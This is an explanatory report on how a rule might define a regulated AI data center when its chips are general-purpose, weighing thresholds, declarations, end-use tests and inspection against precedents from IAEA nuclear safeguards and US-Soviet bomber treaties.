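# Defining a regulated AI facility by purpose when the hardware is general purpose

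## What has to be defined, and four ways of defining it

A regulated facility is a site whose operator has legal duties because of what goes on there. A reactor operator has to admit nuclear inspectors, for example, and a company that makes certain toxic chemicals has to report how much it makes. Governments and researchers are working out similar duties for the sites where companies build and run the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes as an example a typical rule under which states could deploy powerful models widely only after someone had evaluated the risks to international security. Whoever writes such a rule has to say which sites it covers, which is hard because the equipment is dual-use, meaning that it serves permitted purposes as well as restricted ones. A rule based on the equipment alone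 would cover a good deal of ordinary computing.

### The parts of an AI data center

An AI data center is one or more buildings that house computers specialized for AI. The main component is the accelerator, a chip such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) that does many calculations in parallel. Accelerators share a circuit board with memory, several boards make up a server, and racks of servers with their support equipment form a compute cluster. One data center may house several clusters. Accelerators working on the same model constantly exchange partial results, and they stand idle if the links between them are slow. A compute cluster is therefore a set of computers whose links are fast enough for them to work on one task.

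Nearly all the electricity the chips use becomes heat, so the cooling plant is large too. The 96 AI data centers in a database kept by the research organization Epoch AI together have capacity for 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of computing equipment. Cooling and other overhead bring the total to 19.6 GW, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW.

Epoch AI treats neighboring buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or an operator and, as a rule of thumb, are within 10 km of each other. The buildings do not need a network between them. That is a sensible convention for a map, but a regulator might want a different one, because two halls can work on one task as a cluster does only if they are connected, and they can do so even if they belong to different companies.

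Regulators measure computing in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, so a limit in FLOP applies to a job, while a limit in FLOP/s applies to a machine. Analysts often convert a site's speed into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of one Nvidia H100 accelerator, about 990 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format known as half precision. Epoch AI instead uses the chip's 8-bit speed, 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. Some chips gain more speed than others from the shorter format, so a rule in H100-equivalents has to name the format, because a site's total can depend on which one is used.

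Ten thousand H100s have a peak speed of about 10^19 FLOP/s. Baker and colleagues note that training commonly reaches around half of peak, so such a cluster does about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A cluster of 9,000 could do the same job in 111 days. Baker and colleagues therefore give no exact figure for "large-scale" computing and describe it only as thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

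### One hall, many jobs

A workload is the job a computer is running at a given time. Training is the workload that sets a model's internal numbers, by passing huge amounts of data through the model and adjusting the numbers a little each time. Inference is the workload that runs the finished model, for instance when a chatbot answers a question. Developers also fine-tune finished models, or train them further on a smaller scale. Fine-tuning needs less computing than the original training, but *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), a study of AI's effects on the electricity grid, notes that developers often do it more frequently.

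The same accelerators also do work that has nothing to do with AI. A weather forecaster divides the atmosphere into millions of cells and applies the same equations to each. A film studio computes the color of every pixel in every frame. Both jobs suit a chip that repeats one operation across a long array of numbers, and so does a neural network, which consists mostly of multiplications of large tables. Weather codes have traditionally used longer number formats than the newest AI chips are designed for, but the fit is close enough that the presence of GPUs does not establish what a data hall is for.

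An operator can also change what a data center is used for without altering the building. *Flexible Training Workloads in Large-Scale AI Data Centers for Transient-Stability Support* (2026) describes "mixed-use" data centers that mainly serve users but keep training jobs ready to run on spare power capacity when the grid needs a larger load. A whole site can also switch to a different company's use. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the site of about 300,000 H100-equivalents that its competitor xAI had built in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The site would have needed reassessment that spring under a definition based on who trains what there, but not under one based on its machines.

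### Why proposals start with large clusters

Baker and colleagues reject data, algorithms and electricity as alternatives to chips for tracking AI development, because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up hardly any space. Large clusters of chips are easier to track, partly because there are few of them. In September 2026, 86 sites held 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Ownership is even more concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding 71 percent at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Large clusters are also expensive. The leading system of March 2025, an earlier stage of Colossus, had 200,000 chips that cost $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts (MW), according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Outsiders can also find large clusters in satellite images, building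 permits and company announcements.

A facility's size is a poor guide to its purpose. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (September 2026) estimates that one Nebraska site has 199,000 H100-equivalents, 237 MW of computing equipment and a capital cost of $9.0 billion, but it lists the site's user, Google DeepMind, as speculative. Epoch AI also estimates that the five best-resourced developers of the most capable models had less than half of the computing capacity at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers and systems such as those that choose posts and advertisements for social media feeds.

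### Lists, and four alternatives to them

The older way to control a technology is to list its special equipment, describing each item closely so that officials can license or count it. This works well if the item has few other buyers. It is harder to do for AI, because some consumer chips are useful too. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) limits its analysis of AI agreements to accelerators and leaves consumer GPUs and ordinary processors for later research, without claiming that these are harmless. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming GPUs match 33 H100s. A list of every useful chip would include hardware sold in shops and used at home.

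A declaration is a formal statement by an operator or a state of what a site is and does. The declaring party knows the most about the site but may also have the most reason to misrepresent it, so a regime that relies on declarations has to check that they are correct and complete. Baker and colleagues divide this into four tasks: confirming that operators did what they declared, that the declared work obeys the rules, that no declared cluster also does undeclared work, and that no undeclared cluster exists. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared clusters to fail first as the relevant cluster size shrinks.

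A threshold is a level of some measured quantity, such as FLOP/s, megawatts or number of chips, above which a rule applies. Two officials with the same measurements will reach the same answer, which is a large advantage in court or in a treaty dispute. There is less agreement on which quantity and level to use. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would begin monitoring or licensing anywhere from 16 H100s to about 1,000.

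An end-use test applies a rule based on how someone uses an item or a site, or is known to intend to use it. Of the four methods, this comes closest to what regulators care about, but it requires evidence of conduct and intention, which can't be seen from the building itself. One version, which export lawyers call a catch-all control, requires a license for any item, listed or not, if the exporter knows or hears from the government that the buyer intends a forbidden use. Another version, used in treaties, is the general-purpose criterion, which covers everything of a given kind except what people hold for permitted purposes, in types and quantities that fit those purposes.

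Inspection by outsiders is mainly a means of checking the other three, but in doubtful cases the inspectors' findings decide whether a site counts as regulated. Exporting governments may make post-shipment verification visits to check that a machine is where it should be and is used as the buyer agreed. Treaties often provide for managed access, under which a site may hide its secrets as long as it still shows that it complies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections of data centers as deployable now, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

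Real regimes mix these methods. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines several such regimes. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow combined numerical limits on nuclear arms with data exchanges, satellite monitoring and visits. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons receives declarations, inspects sites routinely and can send a team at short notice when one member accuses another. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states, agrees on lists of arms and dual-use goods but has no comparable inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections either, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons program until defectors exposed it.

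Combining several methods does not guarantee that secret activity will be detected. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines accounts of declared nuclear material with inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images, but an Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002.

### Five questions for any definition

Some criteria look exact on paper but are useless to outsiders, who can't observe whether a site meets them. For AI sites, what outsiders can observe depends on scale. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW and need tall cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd beside a building of about 2,000 square meters. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling plant resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the whole installation fits in a 12-meter container.

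A criterion that outsiders can observe may still fail to separate restricted sites from permitted ones. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by their distinguishability, meaning how easily military uses can be told apart from civilian ones. Battleships are easy to tell from cargo vessels, but many military drones look the same as civilian drones. When a technology is hard to distinguish, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections before they can trust an agreement. AI hardware seems to fall mostly in that group when seen from outside, but *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used close measurements of a GPU's electrical current to tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy.

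Definitions also go out of date at different speeds. A threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have covered only the world's largest AI data center in September 2024. By May 2026 the largest had about 760,000, and Epoch AI finds that this record has doubled every seven months. The record for power has doubled only every ten months, because newer chips do more computing per watt. If both trends ran for 35 months, computing capacity at the largest site would grow 32-fold and power about 11-fold, so a threshold in megawatts would go out of date more slowly. Neither threshold accounts for better methods, which let a developer reach the same ability with less computing. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that models can gain new abilities from longer reasoning at inference, without a new training run to count.

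Operators respond to rules, so a definition has to account for how easily they can alter a site to fall outside it. If the threshold were 10,000 chips, a company could build two halls of 9,000 each. Baker and colleagues partly address this by counting all the chips under one entity's control as a single cluster, wherever they are, though the regulator must then find out who controls which chips. How much an operator loses by altering a site matters as much as whether the alteration is possible. Splitting a cluster slows the work only a little if the halls have a fast link, but much more if the chips have to wait for one another.

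Finally, applying a criterion takes money and can expose secrets. Vaynman and Volpe use "integration" to mean how widely a technology is used across military and civilian life. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspector learns that has nothing to do with the agreement. They find that states have almost never reached arms control agreements on technologies that are both indistinguishable and highly integrated, such as drones and cyber weapons. Daley places AI computing between missile silos and biotechnology. Clusters are physical and need a great deal of power, but a single cluster may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. An inspector who asked about chip inventories and network traffic could learn how fast a country can mobilize its computers and where its bottlenecks are.

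### Two ways of being wrong

Any definition of a regulated facility can cover harmless sites or miss relevant ones, and changing it to reduce one error usually increases the other. Suppose a country has 200 sites with a large, steady demand for electricity. Companies train advanced AI models at 20 of them, and the other 180 are ordinary data centers, cryptocurrency mines and factories. The invented figures below show how three rules might classify these sites.

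| Rule | Relevant sites covered (of 20) | Relevant sites missed | Harmless sites covered (of 180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 MW | 18 | 2 | 90 |
| Over 50 MW | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Over 10 MW, then an inspection of each site | 17 | 3 | 10 |

The 10 MW rule misses few relevant sites, but five out of six of the sites it covers are harmless. Raising the threshold to 50 MW excludes most of the harmless sites, but also eight relevant ones. Inspecting sites above a low threshold does best overall, though it requires 108 visits and the inspectors wrongly clear one relevant site. Most sites in the 10 MW group are harmless because harmless sites were much more common to begin with, and even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when its targets are rare.

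In practice, a power threshold would probably produce many false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which its makers think is probably too low, and 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, some as large as 500 MW. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that even a meter tuned to the cycle of AI training will also respond to other loads with a similar cycle. Detection methods can also miss sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program for finding data centers in satellite images that recognized every one above 10 MW in its sample and none below.

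How much of each error to accept is a political decision, and disagreement over it can prevent an agreement. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some on-site inspections were necessary. Daley recalls that Moscow offered three a year, Washington asked for seven, and neither figure came from the science. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

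## Nuclear safeguards define a facility by its material (1946–1978)

Reactors raised the problem of dual-use sites long before data centers did. A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, so an enrichment plant has to raise the share. Plutonium forms in a reactor's fuel as the reactor runs, and a reprocessing plant can extract it. Power companies use the same kinds of plant, although most of their reactors run on uranium enriched to 5 percent or less.

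*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), by a committee led by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, sorted nuclear activities into dangerous and safe ones. An activity was dangerous if it solved, or could solve after subtle alterations, one of the main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and building the weapon. Mining uranium, enriching it, making plutonium and researching explosives therefore counted as dangerous. Medical tracers and small research reactors counted as safe.

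The committee wanted the classification to hold whatever the operator intended, so it looked at the quantity and quality of the material on site. It thought an operator could "denature" plutonium or uranium-235 by mixing it with other isotopes that spoil it for bombs but not for reactors. A site was safe if its material was both denatured and too little for a bomb, provided the site did not make much usable material. A site that met only one of these conditions might be safe under supervision. The committee counted even large power reactors as safe, estimating that a state that seized a reactor's fuel would need two or three years to make a few weapons.

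That distinction has lasted better for uranium than for plutonium. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary still treats uranium below 20 percent enrichment as unusable in a weapon without further processing. But it treats plutonium as usable whatever its mix of isotopes, unless at least 80 percent of it is plutonium-238. The committee had warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed".

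### Why the committee distrusted inspection

In 1946 the committee unanimously rejected the simplest plan, which was to let every country develop atomic energy, have each promise not to build bombs, and send inspectors to check. Peaceful and military work were identical for much of their course, so inspectors would have to judge a government's good faith rather than look for a forbidden machine. Any country that doubted its neighbor's promise would have reason to start its own secret work.

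*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also raises practical objections. One enrichment plant of the type then in use would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. Skilled scientists would not want a job auditing and policing. An agency that only inspected would also fall behind the technology, and its staff could not look for a process they had never heard of. The committee proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would run the dangerous activities itself and leave the safe ones to nations and companies. Inspectors would then have far less to check, because any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

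The Soviet Union blocked a version of this plan at the United Nations. Governments eventually built a system of national ownership and international inspection, which was much closer to the one the committee had rejected.

### What counts as a facility

The IAEA at first inspected particular plants and shipments under separate agreements. Since 1970, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has required members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards (the IAEA's term for its accounting and inspection measures) on all nuclear material in peaceful use. The IAEA set out the standard text for NPT safeguards agreements in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known to specialists as INFCIRC/153.

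Paragraph 106 lists the types of plant that count as facilities: reactors, critical facilities (small experimental assemblies that sustain a chain reaction), conversion, fabrication, reprocessing and isotope separation plants, and separate storage installations. It also counts any location that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material, so a laboratory of no listed type is a facility if it regularly works with enough plutonium.

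An effective kilogram is a unit of weight adjusted for usefulness in a bomb. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the weight in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, written as a fraction. A kilogram enriched to 60 percent therefore counts as 0.36, and a kilogram enriched to 5 percent counts as 0.0025, or 1/144 as much. A kilogram of natural uranium counts as 0.0001.

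The IAEA plans its inspections around a different unit, the significant quantity. This is the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded", allowing for manufacturing losses. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 percent and above), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium of lower enrichment. The table converts both units into the total weight of material.

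| Material | Weight equal to one effective kilogram | Weight equal to one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 8 kg |
| Uranium, 90% enriched | 1.2 kg | 28 kg |
| Uranium, 60% enriched | 2.8 kg | 42 kg |
| Uranium, 20% enriched | 25 kg | 125 kg |
| Uranium, 5% enriched | 400 kg | 1,500 kg |
| Natural uranium | 10,000 kg | 10,000 kg |

A site that uses the most dangerous materials becomes a facility well before it holds enough for a bomb, while a site that uses natural uranium can hold tonnes before it becomes one. Sites that hold less must still report what they have and where, but they are classed as "locations outside facilities" and have lighter duties.

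Iran's stockpile shows the effect of the weighting. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that in June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent and 6,024.4 kg enriched up to 5 percent, both as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process. If each stock was enriched to its upper limit, the larger one contained more uranium-235, about 301 kg compared with 265 kg. But the smaller one amounted to 159 effective kilograms and 10.6 significant quantities, compared with 15 effective kilograms and 4 significant quantities for the larger.

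The effective kilogram also determines how much inspection a site can receive. A site with five effective kilograms or less gets at most one routine inspection a year. For a larger plant that handles plutonium, the annual maximum is 30 person-days times the square root of its effective kilograms, or 450 person-days if that is greater. A plant with 400 effective kilograms could receive 600 person-days a year, a small fraction of what 300 resident inspectors would have supplied.

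The definition leaves out some sites that matter a great deal to a weapons program, including mines and ore-processing plants, which the 1946 committee had considered dangerous. It also leaves out Iran's heavy water plant at Khondab. Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium and make plutonium, but the plant handles no nuclear material, and the IAEA notes that it is "not a nuclear facility".

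### How the accounts work

The inspected state keeps records of its nuclear material, and the IAEA checks them. The state sends the IAEA an initial report of all its nuclear material. Operators then divide their plants into material balance areas, zones in which they can measure all the material that enters and leaves. They record each change, and the state reports it to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which it occurred. Operators also periodically measure the material actually present. Inspectors compare the records with the reports, take their own measurements and samples, and use seals and cameras to confirm that nobody has moved material between visits.

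Suppose a plant making plutonium fuel starts the year with 120 kg, receives 60 kg and ships 70 kg. Its books should show 110 kg. The staff measure 107 kg, which leaves 3 kg of "material unaccounted for". Some gap is normal, because scales and chemical tests have errors and powder sticks to pipes and filters. If the standard error of the whole balance is 2 kg, chance alone would produce a shortfall at least this large about one time in 15. If the standard error is 1 kg, chance would do so only about once in 700, and inspectors would have good reason to question the operator.

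The method gets weaker as plants get bigger. At a plant that processes 800 kg of plutonium a year, a standard error of 1 percent is 8 kg, or one significant quantity. Inspectors could not use the annual balance alone to tell the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium from ordinary error. The IAEA's remedies include more frequent balances and the seals and cameras.

Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that a significant quantity is not the minimum amount of material a bomb needs, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. He argues that if the IAEA halved its figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. The IAEA still uses the figures from its first glossary, published in 1980, partly because changing them would be expensive and politically difficult.

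The stated objective of safeguards is to detect in time the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to prove that anyone is building a bomb. An operator who cannot account for 8 kg of plutonium has a problem even if nobody can establish a motive.

### When a state has to declare a site

The standard agreement requires states to send design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters a new facility. The detailed rules, known as Code 3.1, originally set the deadline at 180 days before the material was due. This deadline fitted a definition based on material, since a building without nuclear material was not yet of interest. It also let a state build most of an enrichment plant before telling the IAEA.

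In 1992, after inspectors had found undeclared nuclear work in Iraq, the IAEA's Board changed the rule to require states to report a new facility as soon as they decided to build it or authorized construction. Iran had not yet accepted the change when, during a 2003 visit by the IAEA's Director General, it first told him about two enrichment plants at Natanz, one of them nearly complete. According to the IAEA's account of the visit, Iran then agreed to the new rule.

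Iran announced in March 2007 that it would go back to the 180-day version. The IAEA replied that a state could not change the arrangement alone. According to the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), Iran was acting inconsistently with the detailed arrangements, but it was difficult to call this a breach of the safeguards agreement itself, because the IAEA had accepted the old timing for some 22 years. Iran also refused inspectors access to a reactor under construction at Arak, arguing that visits were not yet due. The legal adviser rejected that argument because the code governs when a state sends information, not when inspectors may check it.

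Iran stopped applying the newer rule again in February 2021, and by June 2026 it was the only state with significant nuclear activities under such an agreement that did not apply it. That month the IAEA's Board called the rule a legal obligation for Iran, in a resolution that passed by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. The clearest example of the harm from late notice is Isfahan, where Iran declared a new enrichment plant on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

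The newer rule gives earlier warning, but a decision to build, which may be only a conversation in a ministry, is harder for outsiders to check than the physical arrival of uranium.

### Trigger lists and "especially designed or prepared"

In addition to safeguards on what a state has, export rules help determine what it can get. The NPT bars its members from supplying nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply. The same condition covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce the most sensitive material. Exporting countries turned the phrase into lists that customs officers could use, and published the first in 1974. People call them trigger lists because the sale of a listed item triggers safeguards. Also in 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes. The Nuclear Suppliers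 Group, which included more exporters, published its own guidelines in 1978.

A later edition of these rules, the IAEA's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2000), requires the buyer's government to formally rule out any use of the goods in a nuclear explosive. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* also state that if inspection becomes impossible and the buyer refuses other checks, the buyer should let the supplier take the goods back.

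Whether an item is "especially designed or prepared" depends on how its maker designed or adapted it, not on what the buyer wants it for. The test works for a reactor vessel, which has no other market. It is less useful for a precision lathe, which can shape parts for an enrichment centrifuge but was built for general engineering. Such a lathe fell outside the trigger list, and suppliers did not agree on a separate list of dual-use equipment until 1992.

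For some materials with ordinary uses, exporters combined several conditions. Graphite, for example, is used in furnace electrodes as well as reactors. In the version of the list that states use to report exports under the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that widened inspectors' access, graphite is covered only if it is purer than five parts per million boron equivalent, is denser than 1.5 grams per cubic centimeter and is for use in a reactor. The amount must also exceed 30 tonnes for one country in 12 months. The purity limit refers to boron because boron absorbs the neutrons that keep a reactor running. Most industrial buyers don't need graphite that pure in that quantity, so the technical conditions exclude most ordinary sales and officials rely less on the buyer's stated purpose.

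The glossary similarly defines an enrichment plant as any plant especially designed for enrichment, or containing essential equipment capable of it, "other than analytical instruments". Without that exception, a laboratory machine that separates isotopes to measure them might qualify.

### Why a material made a good definition

Nuclear regulators could define sites by their contents because no one can make a bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are rare and measurable. Few harmless businesses keep either, so the definition produces few false alarms. Iran, which has one of the most closely watched nuclear programs, had 22 declared facilities in 2026 and one location outside them. The amount needed for a bomb depends mainly on physics, so a figure from 1980 is still usable.

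The IAEA's accounts of Iran's uranium were precise while inspectors had access. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60 percent in June 2025, and it had verified 432.9 kg of that. A year later it could provide no information on the stock's size or location. Accounting is also of little use when a state doesn't declare its material, which is how Iran's early work escaped it.

### Are AI chips a counterpart?

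The case for treating accelerators as the fissile material of AI is that they are needed and scarce, the qualities that led Baker and colleagues to track chips. In one respect, chips are easier to account for than plutonium powder. The IAEA distinguishes plants that handle loose material from "item facilities", such as most reactors, where inspectors count and identify whole units. A data center would resemble an item facility, because inspectors could count the chips in its racks and measurement error could not hide a missing one.

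But an operator can train a forbidden model on chips that never leave the building, and the chip count will be correct every day. Nuclear accounting works differently because someone who wants a bomb must at some point take plutonium out of the civilian fuel cycle, and the accounts detect its absence. Inspectors of chips would also have to account for how the chips' time is used. If the operator of the 10,000-chip cluster described earlier hid a tenth of its work for a year, the hidden part would come to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than a third of what the whole cluster does in 100 days.

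The comparison with significant quantities also fails because a cluster slightly too small for a job can finish it by running longer, whereas seven kilograms of plutonium do not become eight over time. Regulators would also have to keep lowering the threshold as methods improved. Moore's point about cost would apply each time, because every reduction would bring in more sites and require more inspections.

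AI hardware also has no clear counterpart to enrichment. Reactor fuel is measurably different from bomb material, and converting it takes an enrichment plant and several months. An accelerator needs only new software to switch from permitted to restricted work, and even consumer GPUs cannot be treated as a safe grade of hardware.

In these respects an accelerator is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. It does the processing, and the product is a trained model, which anyone with access can copy. Nuclear law regulates a hall of centrifuges because uranium passes through it, and inspectors can weigh the uranium entering and leaving. A data center processes information, which inspectors cannot weigh and which may be the operator's most valuable secret.

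## Making dual-capable bombers look different (1979–2018)

In the 1970s, American and Soviet negotiators wanted to limit the aircraft that could deliver nuclear weapons between continents. Large bombers were dual-capable, meaning that the same airframe could carry nuclear or conventional weapons. With extra fuel tanks, it could also refuel other planes in flight. Neither side had inspectors on the other's territory, so the accounts that inspectors keep for uranium would not work for bombers. Both sides relied mainly on satellites, which could photograph the airframe but not the wiring or the cargo.

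### The rule in SALT II

In June 1979, Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, known as SALT II after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced it. It set a combined limit of 2,400 for each side's strategic weapons, mainly long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. The treaty defines heavy bombers by type, not by use. The American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev all count, as would any future type that could do the same job at least as well. Every aircraft of a listed type is a heavy bomber, whatever it is carrying. To leave one out of the count, a country had to make it look different.

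An airplane of a listed type is left out of the count only if it has "functionally related observable differences" from other aircraft of that type which indicate that it cannot perform a heavy bomber's mission. "Observable" means that the other side can verify the difference by "national technical means", the treaty's term for satellites and other surveillance equipment that a state operates itself. A missing cable inside the fuselage would not qualify. "Functionally related" means that the difference affects whether the plane can do the job, for instance because it no longer has a bomb bay. The owner's plans for the plane do not affect the count.

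A painted mark would fail this test. A satellite could see a red stripe on a tanker, but a ground crew could paint the same stripe on a nuclear bomber overnight without affecting its ability to fly or drop bombs. The stripe would therefore show only what the owner claimed about the plane. If a plane has no means of holding or releasing a bomb, that is evidence of what it can do even if its owner is lying.

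The Soviet Union was using 31 Myasishchev aircraft as tankers, and it promised to give them functionally related differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The text does not specify what to change, but it allows "cooperative measures" to help the other side's satellites. These matter because a bomb bay is on the underside of an aircraft, out of a satellite's view.

Negotiators also made exceptions to their rule. The Tupolev-142, a submarine hunter based on the Tupolev-95, would have been hard to exempt on its looks, so they agreed to treat it as a different type and added that this set no precedent. They set an easier test for B-52s. Bombers equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 km counted toward a second, lower limit. An existing B-52 could stay out of that group if it had any externally visible difference from the B-52s equipped for those missiles, even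 one that did not affect what the plane could do.

Under the treaty, an unarmed drone did not count as a cruise missile if its external design set it apart from one. The treaty also barred both sides from converting unarmed drones into long-range cruise missiles, which the difference in design could not prevent.

According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, neither country ratified SALT II, although both kept to its terms until 1986. Without ratification, the six-month period for altering the tankers never formally began.

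### Inspectors join the satellites

Later treaties let each side send inspectors to the other's bases. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how START I, signed in 1991, required different types of missile to differ in ways that inspectors or satellites could check. States also had to report the dimensions of their missiles and exhibit some items, for instance by opening a roof so a satellite could see in.

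Telling weapons apart could take a lot of work when they looked alike. A 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the two as externally identical. The two governments kept permanent watch at three assembly sites to check that they were not shipping banned missiles. Baker reports that 30 monitors lived and worked near the sites, measuring loads large enough to hold a banned missile and X-raying them when necessary.

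New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and nuclear-capable bombers, and to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. A bomber no longer counted once its owner had converted it to purely conventional use. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017) calls the rules for conversion and elimination "far less demanding" than those of START I. A country could alter the weapons bays and the attachments for underwing pylons, alter the launching equipment, or use another procedure of its own. It had to let the other side "confirm the results" and had to exhibit the first example of each conversion.

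Pavel Podvig, an arms control researcher who runs the blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, wrote there in 2018 that, as he understood it, negotiators left out detailed procedures partly because Russia had complained about the cost of conversion and elimination under START I.

The B-1B was the easiest case because the United States converted all of them to conventional use, so nobody had to tell a nuclear B-1B from a conventional one. The B-52H was harder because the Air Force wanted a mixed fleet. New START normally keeps nuclear and converted bombers at separate bases, which helps observers tell them apart, but a side agreement let the United States base the two kinds of B-52H together.

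### What the United States changed

Between 2015 and 2017 the Air Force converted 41 B-52Hs to conventional-only use, 30 of them in the active fleet, and kept 46 nuclear-capable. A Russian letter of December 2018, quoted in The War Zone's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt* (2019), lists the changes. Technicians removed a switch that enabled the nuclear weapons, along with its connection box, and fitted a plate where the switch had been. They also removed cable connectors and capped the loose wires.

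The conversions could not easily have gone much further, because the planes still had to work as bombers. According to Air Force Global Strike Command's *AFGSC completes first New START bomber conversion*, the process preserved the aircraft's full conventional capabilities. A tanker can do without a bomb bay, but a conventional B-52H needs the bay, the pylons and the range. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty* reports that the converted aircraft can carry a conventional long-range cruise missile, the JASSM-ER. Only the arming equipment is used solely for the nuclear mission, and it is small and sits inside the plane.

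The Air Force did make converted B-52Hs look different from the outside. Before the work began, its commander for long-range bombers told a symposium that the change would be "outboard visible", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Nuclear-capable B-52Hs have a triangular fin about 30 cm long on each side of the rear fuselage, and converted ones do not. Scappatura and Tanter (2024), in *Nuclear-capable B-52H Stratofortress bombers*, report that the fins are apparently dead antennas from old jamming equipment. In SALT II terms, the fins are an observable difference unrelated to function.

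The fins still proved useful to people outside government. From published photographs, Scappatura and Tanter classified 75 of the 76 active B-52Hs with high confidence. In 2025 an account on X used the fins to identify a nuclear-capable B-52H on a Caribbean mission near Venezuela, according to Army Recognition (2025). But these observers had to assume that the Air Force was using the fins honestly, and the absence of a fin does not prove that the Air Force has removed the arming equipment.

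The Navy had a similar problem with submarines. It disabled four missile tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, 56 in all, by removing the gas generators that eject a missile and bolting the covers shut, as Podvig understands it. The remaining tubes still held nuclear missiles.

### Russia's objection and the American reply

Both governments announced in February 2018 that they had met New START's limits. *U.S., Russia Meet New START Limits* (Fedasiuk 2018) counts 252 on-site inspections and more than 14,700 notifications since the treaty took effect. But the Russian Foreign Ministry said it could not confirm that the converted bombers and tubes were incapable of using nuclear weapons, and it wanted them counted again. The United States had declared exactly the limit of 800 launchers and bombers. Adding the 41 B-52Hs and the 56 tubes would have brought the total to 897.

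Russian inspectors had seen the first converted B-52H in September 2015. Scappatura and Tanter explain why that visit could not have satisfied them. The inspectors could look, photograph and measure, with equipment that included tape measures, flashlights and radiation detectors, but the rules did not let them test what the electronics did. They could see a blocked switch and capped wires, but they had to take the Americans' word that a B-52H cannot arm a nuclear weapon without the missing parts. To check, they would have needed to understand how the arming system worked, which the United States had good reason to keep secret. A radiation detector would not have helped, since the question was whether the plane could use a nuclear weapon, not whether one was on board.

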